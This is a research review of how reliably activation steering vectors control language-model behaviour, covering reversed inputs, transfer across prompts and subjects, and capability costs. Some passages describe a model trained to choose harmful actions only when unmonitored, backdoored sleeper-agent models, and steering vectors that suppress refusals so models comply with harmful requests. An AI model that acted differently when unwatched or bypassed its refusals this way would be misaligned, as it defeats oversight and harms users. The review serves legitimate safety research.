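A preference for one answer letter remained after Tan and colleagues had randomised the labels, and it can determine whether steering has a positive or negative effect on an input. The preferred letter varied. The vector for accepting neutral goal changes worked better when the target answer was B, and one for a model's awareness of being a language model worked better when it was A. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, the word mattered too, and the models were usually easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No". These labels explained a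 large part of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

Balancing the labels, so that half of the pairs subtract A from B and the other half subtract B from A, cancels any constant difference between the letters when the pairs are averaged into a vector. The model can still respond to that vector at a different rate when the target answer is B than when it is A.

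Suppose each unit of a vector's strength adds 1 to the logit difference because of the behaviour, and also adds 2 if the target answer is B or subtracts 2 if it is A. The slope is then 3 for B and −1 for A. If each is the target in half of the questions, the average slope is +1, but the vector lowers the logit difference in half of them. Correcting for a model's ordinary preference for B would not help, because that preference changes the starting score, not the slope. Tan and colleagues suspect that there are other biases of this kind, which could explain some of the large remaining variation.

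### When the prompt changes

Tan and colleagues tested distribution shift by building vectors with a neutral prompt, then testing them with an added user instruction, such as one telling the model that humans were or weren't watching it. In two harder tests, they built the vector under a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and tested it with a user instruction that did the opposite.

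Datasets that steered well under the original prompt mostly steered well under the new ones. The rank correlation was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, where 1 means the order of the datasets did not change. The slopes were smaller on average, especially for Qwen. These correlations are less reassuring than they look, because they are high partly due to datasets that never steer under any prompt. They also describe averages over whole datasets. The amount of variation between inputs was less consistent across prompts, with correlations of 0.535 for Llama and 0.341 for Qwen. We can't tell from either set of correlations whether the same questions were reversed under both prompts.

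Vectors transferred slightly better between two prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both. The correlation between the gap in behaviour and the success of the transfer was only −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. Even a weak pattern like this is inconvenient, because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it does not already do.

### Two measures that predict reliability

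*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examined whether the activations used to build a steering vector can predict which behaviours will steer reliably. Braun (2025) extended that analysis in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Both used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of the kind just described, with 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. They counted an input as reversed if steering at a strength of 1 lowered the logit difference. Roughly a third of all inputs were reversed, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

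**Directional agreement** measures how well the individual training pairs agree with their average. Each pair gives a difference $\Delta_i = h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}$, and the steering vector $v$ is the mean of these differences. The measure is their average cosine with it:

$$\bar{c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Delta_i \cdot v}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Two made-up behaviours with two training pairs each, in a space of two dimensions, show how it works. All four differences have length 5.

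| | Differences | Steering vector | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour with high agreement | (4.8, 1.4) and (4.8, −1.4) | (4.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| Behaviour with low agreement | (1.4, 4.8) and (1.4, −4.8) | (1.4, 0) | 0.28 |

In the second row, most of each difference cancels in the average, and what remains is a short vector that resembles neither pair.

Braun found the same cancellation in real data. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences have the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector is the vector's length divided by theirs, so these ratios correspond to cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. The typical cosine between random directions in a space of this size is 0.016. The differences therefore have at least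 a weak common tendency in all the datasets, but even in the most steerable ones they are some way from sharing a single direction.

**Separation** compares the two classes of examples, those that end with the answer showing the behaviour and those that end with its opposite. Each activation gets a position along the line through the two class averages. The discriminability index is the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread within a class:

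$$d' = \frac{\lvert \mu_{+} - \mu_{-} \rvert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_{+}^2 + \sigma_{-}^2)}}$$

If the class averages are +1 and −1 and the standard deviation within each class is 0.25, $d'$ is 8 and the classes barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, $d'$ is 1. With bell-shaped distributions, a random example of the behaviour then falls on the wrong side of a random counterexample about 24% of the time.

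Across the 36 datasets, higher values of either measure were associated with larger steering effects and fewer reversed inputs. The link with reversed inputs is more informative, because some correlation with effect size is almost automatic. High agreement makes the vector longer, and a longer vector steers more strongly at the same nominal strength. Stronger steering does not by itself correct the direction of a reversed input, at least while effects are roughly proportional to strength.

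Later work suggests that the pattern extends beyond one chat model from 2023. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested six newer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two classes. Its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in every model, and directional agreement predicted steerability nearly as well.

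This ratio also includes the length of the vector, so the same objection applies. On the persona datasets, however, the full ratio generally predicted steerability better than its numerator or denominator alone, except in one model. The study measured steerability as the slope of the average response, so the ratio predicts how strongly a dataset responds to steering on average, but doesn't directly predict how many of its inputs move in the wrong direction.

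Good separation does not guarantee that a vector will steer as intended. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found vectors in the outputs of attention heads that distinguish a concept well but steer the model away from it when added.

### Is the behaviour or the training data at fault?

Low agreement has at least two possible causes. The model may not represent the behaviour along a single direction, or the training examples may not reveal that direction clearly. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* left both possibilities open. Braun concluded that unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data cannot fix it.

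The main evidence is a comparison of seven ways of building the vector, which differ in what the training prompt includes. It could include the chosen answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or any combination of these. All seven prompt types produced a positive effect on average, and none was clearly the best. The vector had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of test inputs, depending on the prompt type. This share was 9.5% to 22.5% in the six most steerable datasets and around half in the six least steerable.

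Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but many of them worked well on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8. If seven quite different prompts all fail on the same behaviours, the cause is probably the behaviours rather than the prompts.

The amount of data is also unlikely to be the cause. For most datasets, a vector built from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one built from 500, and the comparison used 250 pairs.

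But the seven prompt types all used the same questions. If the questions in a dataset are ambiguous, or mix two behaviours under one name, the problem affects every vector, whatever instructions or examples surround the questions. It also affects the test set, which comes from the same source. Tan and colleagues found that Llama and Qwen largely agreed on which datasets were steerable, with a rank correlation of 0.769. Both models may have difficulty representing certain behaviours, but badly written datasets would explain the agreement just as well. A better test would compare vectors made from several independently written sets of questions about one behaviour.

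Braun's results on individual inputs also suggest that the representation alone doesn't determine a vector's effect. The seven prompt types succeeded and failed on the same datasets, but their correlations across individual questions were mixed, and vectors from the five-example prompts were negatively correlated with many of the others. So the way someone builds a vector affects which inputs it reverses, even if it has little effect on how many.

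Similarly, adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts greatly increased agreement but did not make the vectors more reliable. With an instruction and no appended answer, ten pairs were enough to give a nearly stable vector for most datasets. The differences probably agreed because every pair contained the same instruction, so their agreement is weak evidence about the behaviour. Because agreement can rise without any gain in reliability, it is a useful warning sign within one recipe but a poor target to optimise. Braun partly allows for this, noting that the findings are correlations and that a coherent representation could cause both high agreement and good steering.

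Braun trained classifiers to tell the two classes apart, and even for less steerable datasets they found directions along which the classes barely overlapped. This is weak evidence that CAA misses a better direction. With 1,000 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a direction that separates the classes almost always exists, even if the labels are random. Braun also measured the separation on the same activations used to train the classifiers.

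Bhattarai and Alhanai ran a cleaner test using a simulation in which the true feature direction is known. They built artificial activations by adding a target feature to a background of 20 to 120 other active features, then computed a CAA vector from 400 pairs. The target always had its own direction, as the linear representation hypothesis assumes, but the averaged vector sometimes missed it. Both the signal-to-noise ratio and directional agreement correlated with how closely the vector matched the true direction, with rank correlations of about 0.9. How much the features overlapped barely affected either measure. Low agreement can therefore arise even when the representation is perfectly linear, for instance because the two classes of examples differ only slightly in the target feature. This means that low agreement alone does not show that a representation is non-linear, although the simulation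 does not prove that real failures come from the data.

The averaging itself is a third possible cause. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) kept the model and training pairs the same and changed only the CAA vector. They removed the 15 directions in which a tiny change to the vector has the most sharply curved effect on the model's probability of starting its answer with a suitable word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. These directions contained only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so the resulting vector still had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original.

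The small change made a large difference when three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters wrote full answers. In one Mistral setting, the score for positive sentiment rose from 0.67 with the original vector to 0.97 with the cleaned one. The cleaned vectors also did better in every other sentiment setting. In the sycophancy tests, the original vectors were meant to make the models more honest but made them less honest, and cleaning consistently reduced this loss of honesty.

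I would not read the paper's rates of reversed inputs alongside the ones above, however.

Azizi and colleagues count an input as reversed when the steered model gives the unwanted word a higher probability than the wanted one, whether or not steering caused this. By that standard, random vectors "reversed" 60% to 86% of inputs in most settings, whereas a fair measure of change would give about half. The researchers also built each vector from only 20 pairs, which by Braun's measurements is too few for a stable average in many datasets. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing noise that more data would also have removed.

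These experiments suggest that the prompt template and the number of pairs are unlikely to be the main causes, but they leave open whether the choice of questions is. Using a single vector may also be part of the problem, and *IDEEA* (2026) describes this as a central limitation of this family of methods.

### What two-option scores can show

Nearly all of the evidence on reversed inputs comes from two-option questions. Researchers have good reason to use them, because they can read the model's logits directly on the same question with and without the vector, so random sampling and a judge's opinion don't affect the comparison. Tan and colleagues checked that the two answer letters consistently had the highest logits, so the score covers the answers the model was likely to give. They preferred logits to probabilities because logits should respond more linearly.

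However, the share of reversed inputs counts a drop of 0.01 the same as a drop of 3, so a dataset full of tiny changes can look as bad as one with large reversals. The share also depends on how a reversal is defined. The earlier question, whose score changes by $2\alpha - 2\alpha^2$, has a fitted slope of +2 over the seven strengths that Tan and colleagues used. It therefore counts as steerable, although at a strength of 1.5 its score is 1.5 lower than without steering.

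A two-option score also covers only one token, so it can't show whether a longer answer would be fluent, stay on the subject or express the trait strongly. Separate experiments are needed to test whether the results carry over to free text. Some of the measured unreliability may come from the letter bias, which wouldn't affect free text because it has no option letters. But free text may have other biases that two-option tests can't detect. The reversal rate of one third therefore applies to these questions in this format, and is a poor predictor of how a chatbot would behave in use.

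### Fifty behaviours in free text

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) covered a wider range of behaviours and scored written answers instead of option letters. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, using vectors built from 200 examples each. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question. The study reports averages, so it shows which kinds of behaviour respond to steering but not how many individual answers moved the wrong way.

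| Kind of behaviour | Examples | Trait score, steered | Trait score, prompted Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment | deception, sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for style and format were mixed. Steering produced double spacing well but often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters. Bas and Novak explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. They argue that a vector can make a model more anxious or more flattering but can't supply the biography needed to imitate Marie Curie. The model evidently has that knowledge, since a prompt brings it out, so the difficulty must lie in retrieving it by adding a constant vector at one layer.

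The same paper's experiment on steering strength only partly supports the table's ranking. Personas and style reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misalignment peaked lower and declined sooner. Public figures came last in both analyses, so their position is the reliable part of the ranking.

For most behaviours, the trait score rose with steering strength at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A few behaviours, mainly formatting ones, continued to benefit from stronger steering. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompted ones.

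Vectors built from more training examples could be applied at higher strengths before the text broke down, while those from small datasets worked best at low strengths. Bas and Novak attribute this to less noise in the vector, which is plausible. But they also report that the raw difference between the two classes shrank as the number of examples grew. If the vectors became shorter, the same nominal strength would have steered the model less, and that alone would explain some of the extra tolerance. Comparing the vectors at equal relative strength would distinguish between the two explanations.

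Another result in the study seems to contradict Braun, but the two studies measured different things. Across the 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with the trait score. The 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a link as strong as the ones found in two-option tests. However, Bas and Novak measured separation as the raw size of the difference, without dividing by the spread within each class or checking whether the pairs agreed in direction. In the made-up example above, all the differences had length 5, and only their agreement in direction distinguished the good vector from the bad one. Bas and Novak also scored the level of the trait after steering, not the change that steering caused, so a behaviour that the model shows anyway would score well even with a useless vector.

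## Experiments outside the cases used for tuning

Researchers can fix a steering vector's layer and strength, then test it on cases increasingly unlike those used for tuning. These cases range from new questions of the same kind to text altered to make steering fail. Raj's November 2026 study of CAA vectors is the fullest such test and covers most of this range.

### Setting a limit on the damage

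Raj steered seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5). The behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, a survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Steering could aim to increase or decrease each behaviour, which gives 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

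For each combination, Raj looked for the strongest effect that left the model's other abilities nearly intact. Three standard multiple-choice benchmarks represented those abilities: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a text). Raj chose the layer by its effect on the behaviour alone, and then chose the strength by this rule:

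$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_{\alpha}\; d\,[B(\alpha) - B(0)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

$B(\alpha)$ is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, and $d$ is +1 or −1 depending on the intended direction. $L_k$ is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$, which makes it a pessimistic estimate. The budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest accuracy loss allowed, set at 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. A strength of zero always satisfies the rule, so the search can end with an unsteered model.

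Suppose strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 produce behavioural gains of 0.05, 0.11, 0.16 and 0.18, with pessimistic losses of 0.8, 2.1, 3.6 and 6.2 points. If the loss is limited to 1 point, the largest gain available is 0.05. It rises to 0.11 with a 3-point limit and 0.16 with a 5-point limit. Raj calls this trade-off the behaviour-capability frontier. The layer was fixed before the benchmarks were introduced, so a different layer might offer a better trade-off than the ones Raj reports.

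### New questions of the same kind

The behavioural effects held up well on new questions. The search produced 109 distinct interventions with nonzero strength. On average, they shifted the probability of the target answer in the intended direction by 0.125 on the validation questions, which Raj used to choose the settings, and by 0.124 on new questions. The rank correlation between the two sets of shifts was 0.945, and each intervention's two shifts differed by 0.019 on average, or about 15% of the typical shift. The correlation is partly due to the mix of interventions, since the same vector often appears at several strengths and a stronger push usually has a larger effect on both sets of questions. The agreement between the averages doesn't depend on this mix.

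Abilities were harder to protect. Raj counted an intervention as usable if, on new data, the whole 95% interval for its behavioural gain lay above zero and its pessimistic loss stayed within budget on all three benchmarks.

| Loss allowed | Combinations steered at all | Usable on new data | Share of those steered | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16.1% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71.4% |
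| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 76.8% |

Raj's main percentages are in the fourth column, which leaves out combinations where the search ended with no steering. The last column is the relevant one for someone who wants to move a particular behaviour in a particular direction, because an unsteered model is safe but gives no control.

At the strictest budget, 23 of the 24 steered combinations still had a clear effect on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the capability limit. The other 15 did not necessarily do more than a point of damage, because a harmless intervention can also fail the limit. For example, an intervention might change 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Accuracy would stay the same, but the 95% interval would extend about one point on either side of the measured change. The intervention would then fail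 a 1-point limit about half the time on one benchmark, and it has to meet the limit on three.

Raj acknowledges that such conservative bounds may partly explain the low survival rate at 1 point. A 3-point budget leaves room for the noise, which probably explains much of the jump from 9 to 40. Raising the budget from 3 to 5 points adds only three more, perhaps because the search can then also pick stronger and more damaging settings.

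Results also differed by model. At 3 points, 12 of Qwen2.5's 14 combinations were usable, compared with 8 of Mistral's 14. The order was different at 1 point, where 4 of the 9 usable interventions were for Mistral and none of the three that the search chose for Llama 2 was usable.

### Why a stable average can hide reversed inputs

Raj measured averages, which can stay the same from one set of questions to the next even if many inputs in each set are reversed. Gains that carry over this closely are therefore consistent with the many reversed inputs in earlier tests.

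Suppose steering raises the probability of the target answer by 0.25 on 65% of questions and lowers it by 0.11 on the rest. The average gain is

$$0.65 \times 0.25 - 0.35 \times 0.11 = 0.124,$$

the same as Raj's figure. In a random set of 300 questions, which is the size of Raj's test set for sycophancy, chance would typically move this average by only about 0.01. A validation set and a test set would therefore agree closely, and about 105 questions in each would be reversed. The intervention would also pass Raj's behavioural test with ease.

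The proportions of good and bad responses repeat from one set to the next. Someone who steers thousands of conversations and cares only about the overall rate can rely on that. It is much less useful to someone who needs the next answer to be right, unless they can also tell which inputs belong to the 35%.

### Whether the direction matters

Adding almost any large enough vector changes a model's output, so Raj compared each of the 109 interventions with three sets of 20 substitute vectors. The first set contained random vectors of the same length. Raj computed the second set from the original examples after swapping the two labels in each pair with a probability of one half. The third set contained random vectors scaled to change the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the CAA vector did.

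| Substitute | Average gain, lowest to highest model | CAA vector above the 97.5th percentile of substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | −0.001 to 0.004 | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.011 to 0.009 | 79 of 109 |
| Random, same disturbance | 0.000 to 0.014 | 92 of 109 |

The CAA vectors averaged between 0.081 and 0.168, depending on the model. The gains therefore come from the learned direction rather than from a general disturbance.

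The shuffled-label vectors have an average effect close to zero, but in the other 30 comparisons at least one of the 20 shuffled vectors did as well as the real one. Some shuffled vectors clearly have a strong effect on the choice between answers, but the average can still be near zero because they push one way about as often as the other. The strong effects may occur because the training pairs contain other differences that affect the choice, such as the answer letter, and some shuffles pick up one of these by chance. With only 20 substitutes per comparison, Raj treats these counts as descriptive and doesn't use them as a significance test.

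### Abilities outside the budget

The budget protected three abilities. Raj then tested the interventions chosen with a 3-point budget on two other abilities, which had not been used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems that require a worked solution, fell by 10.24 percentage points on average. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia text, rose by 6.63%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so a rise means worse predictions.

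The maths result is imprecise because Raj used only 64 questions per condition, so a 10-point loss is six or seven questions. The confidence interval excluded zero in only 14 of 56 conditions, but the other 42 are weak evidence that steering is safe. If steering makes eight correct answers wrong and corrects two others, accuracy falls by 9.4 points and the interval still just reaches zero. The average across all conditions is more informative, though every condition uses the same questions.

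The gap between the protected benchmarks and GSM8K may be partly due to the length of the answers. The protected benchmarks are multiple choice, while a maths problem takes a chain of steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the final answer wrong. The loss on GSM8K may therefore have little to do with mathematics itself.

Relative strength partly predicts this damage. Across the 56 conditions, its rank correlation with the loss was 0.819 for WikiText-2 and 0.572 for GSM8K. Researchers can calculate relative strength before generating any steered answers, so they can use it as a rough warning, though it works better for general language quality than for maths.

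Side effects on other behaviours were harder to foresee. Raj steered one behaviour while measuring another for all 42 ordered pairs, at seven depths in each model and a relative strength of 0.20. When two vectors pointed in similar directions, steering with one tended to raise the other behaviour too, but the correlation between cosine similarity and the side effect was only 0.290. The absolute value of the cosine was almost uncorrelated with the size of the side effect (0.042).

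Depth mattered more. The average change in the other behaviour was about 0.036 at 42% of the way through the network, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. Raj's search had picked a layer at this 42% depth for 15 of 21 model-behaviour pairs in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, so the layers where a behaviour is easiest to steer may also be where steering disturbs other behaviours most.

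### New subjects

Tan and colleagues changed the prompt around a question, and Shih and colleagues changed the meaning of the answer labels. Raj changed the subject, using sycophancy data that contain opinions about natural language processing (NLP) research and about politics. Raj built a vector from each subject and tested it on the other, in all four models. The average effect was in the intended direction in 14 of the 16 conditions, and in 9 of those 14 the interval excluded zero.

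In the nine conditions with a clear gain on the vector's own subject, the median share of that gain that remained on the other subject was 46.5%. This median is a poor forecast for any one case because the individual shares, based on Raj's figures, range from about −70%, where the vector clearly had the opposite of its intended effect, to more than 260%.

A share can exceed 100% because it compares two different test sets, one of which may be easier to steer. Comparing two vectors on the same questions is more informative. Here are the average gains for steering away from sycophancy.

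| Model | Tested on | Vector from the same subject | Vector from the other subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | NLP | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| Llama 2 7B | Politics | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NLP | 0.264 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Politics | 0.032 | 0.070 |
| Mistral 7B | NLP | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| Mistral 7B | Politics | −0.017 | −0.026 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | NLP | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Politics | 0.058 | 0.085 |

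On the NLP questions, vectors from politics were only 27% to 43% as effective as vectors from NLP. On the political questions, the NLP vector worked better than the politics vector for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Closely matching the training data to the test data therefore does not guarantee the best vector, and some sets of examples may produce better vectors than others. The test was also slightly easier than real use, because Raj had chosen the layer and strength using data that mixed both subjects.

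Hallucination vectors transferred better. Raj applied them without adjustment to 150 two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Seven of the eight combinations of model and steering direction had the intended effect, with gains of 0.035 to 0.092 and intervals that excluded zero. The exception was Qwen2.5 steered away from hallucination.

### Converted and regressed answers

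*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) shows that an average change can conceal how steering affects individual questions. The researchers added a misleading hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option. Models often follow such hints without mentioning them in the reasoning they write before answering. The researchers built vectors to make the models mention the hint, then compared the reasoning on each question with and without steering.

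They counted a trace (the written reasoning for one question) as converted if the model mentioned the hint only with steering, and as regressed if it mentioned the hint only without steering. The overall change in the rate is

$$\Delta = \frac{n_{\text{converted}} - n_{\text{regressed}}}{n}.$$

The results below are for the professor hint. BBH is a set of reasoning tasks and GPQA a set of graduate-level science questions.

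| Model | Questions | Converted | Regressed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | MMLU | 29% | 3% | +26 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | BBH | 13% | 3% | +10 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | GPQA | 22% | 16% | +6 points |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | GPQA | 15% | 10% | +5 points |
| Gemma-3 4B | GPQA | 13% | 11% | +2 points |

Steering Gemma-3 12B converted a fair number of traces on both MMLU and GPQA. The results differ mostly in the regressions, so reporting only conversions would make the two settings look far more alike than they are. On GPQA, the unsteered model mentioned the hint in 55% of traces and the regression rate was 16%, so steering suppressed about three in ten of the original mentions. On MMLU, it suppressed about one in twenty.

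Some of these flips would probably happen whichever vector was added. The models generated text without random sampling, but a small disturbance early in a long text can still change the rest. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how many flips to expect from such disturbances alone.

Only the 12-billion-parameter model, which is slightly too large to count as small, improved reliably. Across all four kinds of hint on GPQA, the rate of acknowledging the hint went from 52% to 51% in Gemma-3 4B and from 47% to 48% in Qwen-3.5 9B. In the 12B model it rose from 47% to 54%, while the share of answers that followed the hint barely changed, so steering seems to have made this model more likely to acknowledge the hint without making it more likely to follow it.

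Nguyen and colleagues also swapped vectors between kinds of hint and between question sets. A vector's effect depended mostly on where they applied it and little on where it came from. The effect of a swapped vector correlated closely with that of the vector made for the new setting (0.87 across hints and 0.97 across question sets), but only weakly with how well it had worked in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22).

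The high correlations are partly an artefact, because both effects were measured on the same test questions and against the same unsteered answers. When the researchers measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to about 0.41 and 0.75. Much of that fall is due to the smaller samples, so the pattern may well be real, though the evidence is stronger for question sets than for hints. The steered layer also differed between settings, which makes it hard to attribute the pattern to the questions alone.

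The method used to build the vector also made little difference. On MMLU, four methods raised the rate in Gemma-3 12B by 24 to 28 points. On GPQA, vectors from gradient descent were almost at right angles to the averaged ones (absolute cosines of at most 0.04) but had similar average effects. Those effects were small, so they could easily have been similar anyway, but the result fits the earlier argument that a successful test leaves most of a vector undetermined.

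### Vectors from a single example

If the origin of a vector matters so little, a single example might be enough to make one. The post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes optimising a vector by gradient descent for a chosen response to one prompt. Nguyen and colleagues used about 283 target texts for each of their gradient-descent vectors. The single-example method suits cases where nobody has examples of the bad behaviour to average over.

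The main test used a model that other researchers had trained to choose harmful actions only when a scenario implies that nobody is monitoring it. The model reads a fictional scenario and chooses between a benign action and a harmful one that serves its goals. Each vector came from one monitored scenario. The table gives the share of test scenarios in which the best vector changed the model's choice.

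| The model's usual choice | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Benign action | 93.4% | 1.1% |
| Harmful action | 15.9% | 83.4% |

The vector was supposed to make the model choose harm when added and the benign action when subtracted, so the 93.4% and 83.4% are successes. The transfer is impressive because subtracting the vector corrected the model in a kind of scenario that was absent from the training. An earlier attempt with CAA, which also used only monitored scenarios, had made the model choose harm whether the vector was added or subtracted. But even with the best vector, adding it switched 15.9% of the harmful choices to benign ones when it should have reinforced them.

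These figures are also for the best vector, identified by its test results, and the choice of training example made a large difference. In the post, the same was true of vectors that suppress refusals in Gemma-2-2B. Of 24 such vectors with identical settings, the best made the model comply with 96.9% of the harmful requests in a standard test, and only three exceeded 70%. Someone who trains a vector on one example and deploys it without testing therefore runs a considerable risk that it will work poorly.

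Checking a vector on a few prompts before using it may reduce that risk. For Llama 3.1 8B, the experimenters trained one vector, judged it by eye on a handful of validation prompts, and then reached 93.1% on the test. This was a single trial, but it suggests that people can recognise a good vector before using it widely, even if they can't yet predict which example will produce one.

### Written answers

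Most of Raj's tests offer the model two options. In the free-text test, the four models answered 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, using the unchanged interventions from the 3-point budget. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the behaviour in each answer from 0 to 4, without information about which model wrote it or whether that model was steered.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
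|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy still followed the direction of steering, with a stronger effect on prompts about NLP than on prompts about politics. Steering could reduce refusal but not increase it. Steering in either direction raised the hallucination score by the same amount. The same vectors had carried over well to TruthfulQA, so the change from multiple-choice to written answers seems to have mattered more than the change of questions. Perhaps any strong steering makes a model's factual writing slightly worse, which cancels the benefit of steering away from hallucination. The sample is small, and Raj didn't check the judge's scores against human ones.

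The scores also leave out the worst failures, because Raj removed prompts whose answers never ended, even with the limit raised to 4,096 tokens. All of these answers came from Llama 3.1, on 7 of 24 prompts when it was steered away from refusal and 5 of 24 when it was steered towards hallucination. The refusal vector would be useless in a product because more than a quarter of its answers never ended, yet it had passed every multiple-choice test used to set its strength.

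Suppose, for example, that steering gives each token a 0.5% chance of ruining the text. A one-token answer would stay intact 99.5% of the time, but a 300-token answer would stay intact only $0.995^{300}$, or about 22%, of the time. Real errors are less regular than this and don't always ruin the text, but small disturbances have far more chances to do harm in long answers.

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (2026) found a similar limit in a practical task, writing summaries. Its steering vectors controlled the summaries' topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, but at high strengths they consistently produced repetition and invented facts. Steering can therefore work well in free text, as long as someone chooses the strength by reading the output.

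The type of task matters as well as the length of the answer. Kocielnik and colleagues found the gap between questionnaires and risk-taking by comparing nine ways of extracting a vector, using two tasks and two questionnaires, so a flaw in one extraction method is unlikely to explain it.

### Switching off backdoors

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried steering on backdoors, a problem where the user has no examples of the bad behaviour. A backdoor is a hidden response that someone has trained into a model, and it appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. The researchers worked with 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. They were motivated by the thousands of modified open models on the internet, where an anonymous uploader could have added a backdoor along with the advertised change.

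Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* built detectors for models about to misbehave, using yes-or-no answers to simple questions that gave no sign of the trigger or the bad behaviour. Harabor and colleagues built their first steering direction from six of those questions. It worked no better than random directions, and no single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. This is another case where a direction suited to detection gave no control.

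A direction built from the trigger worked better, which shows that steering can affect a backdoor. But a worried user doesn't know the trigger, and one who did could look for it in the input. For the single-example vectors, the experimenters also had only examples of good behaviour, but they knew what the bad action would be and could optimise a vector for it.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. This could easily mislead researchers who use steering to remove a backdoor, because a broken model no longer shows its backdoor. If they then check general ability with multiple-choice questions, they could conclude that the steering worked when it had broken the model.

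### Altered input text

The harshest test edits the text of each question to defeat the steering vector without changing the question's meaning. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, measured how much steering remained after these edits. They searched for damaging edits, so their results are close to a worst case and don't predict the effect of ordinary typing errors.

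The results for Llama-3.2-3B cover three behaviours and four ways of building the vector. On inputs where the steered model had originally given the target answer a probability above 30%, the alterations weakened the effect in 45% to 98% of cases, depending on the behaviour and the vector. These percentages include any reduction, however small, and random variation alone would weaken about half of the effects. The lower end of the range is therefore about what chance would produce, but the upper end is far above it.

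The share of inputs that steering pushed the right way fell by between 0 and 45 percentage points. In the case with no drop, steering had pushed only half of the inputs the right way to begin with, so the zero is not evidence of robustness. The largest drop, from 97% to 52%, was for an average-difference vector for conscientiousness. The same kind of vector ended at 54% and 45% for the other two behaviours, about what a vector unrelated to the behaviour would achieve. Using a larger model did not prevent such drops, and the largest in Qwen3-14B was 64 points.

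## Benchmarks against prompting and fine-tuning

Most of the tests so far compared a steered model with the same model unsteered. To find out whether steering also beats prompting or fine-tuning, researchers have to give every method the same task and score the results on the same scale.

### AxBench

Much of the later work uses *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). It has 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts come from the labels of SAE features, so a typical one is "terms related to apple trees". The model receives an ordinary instruction unrelated to the concept, and has to follow it while working the concept into its answer.

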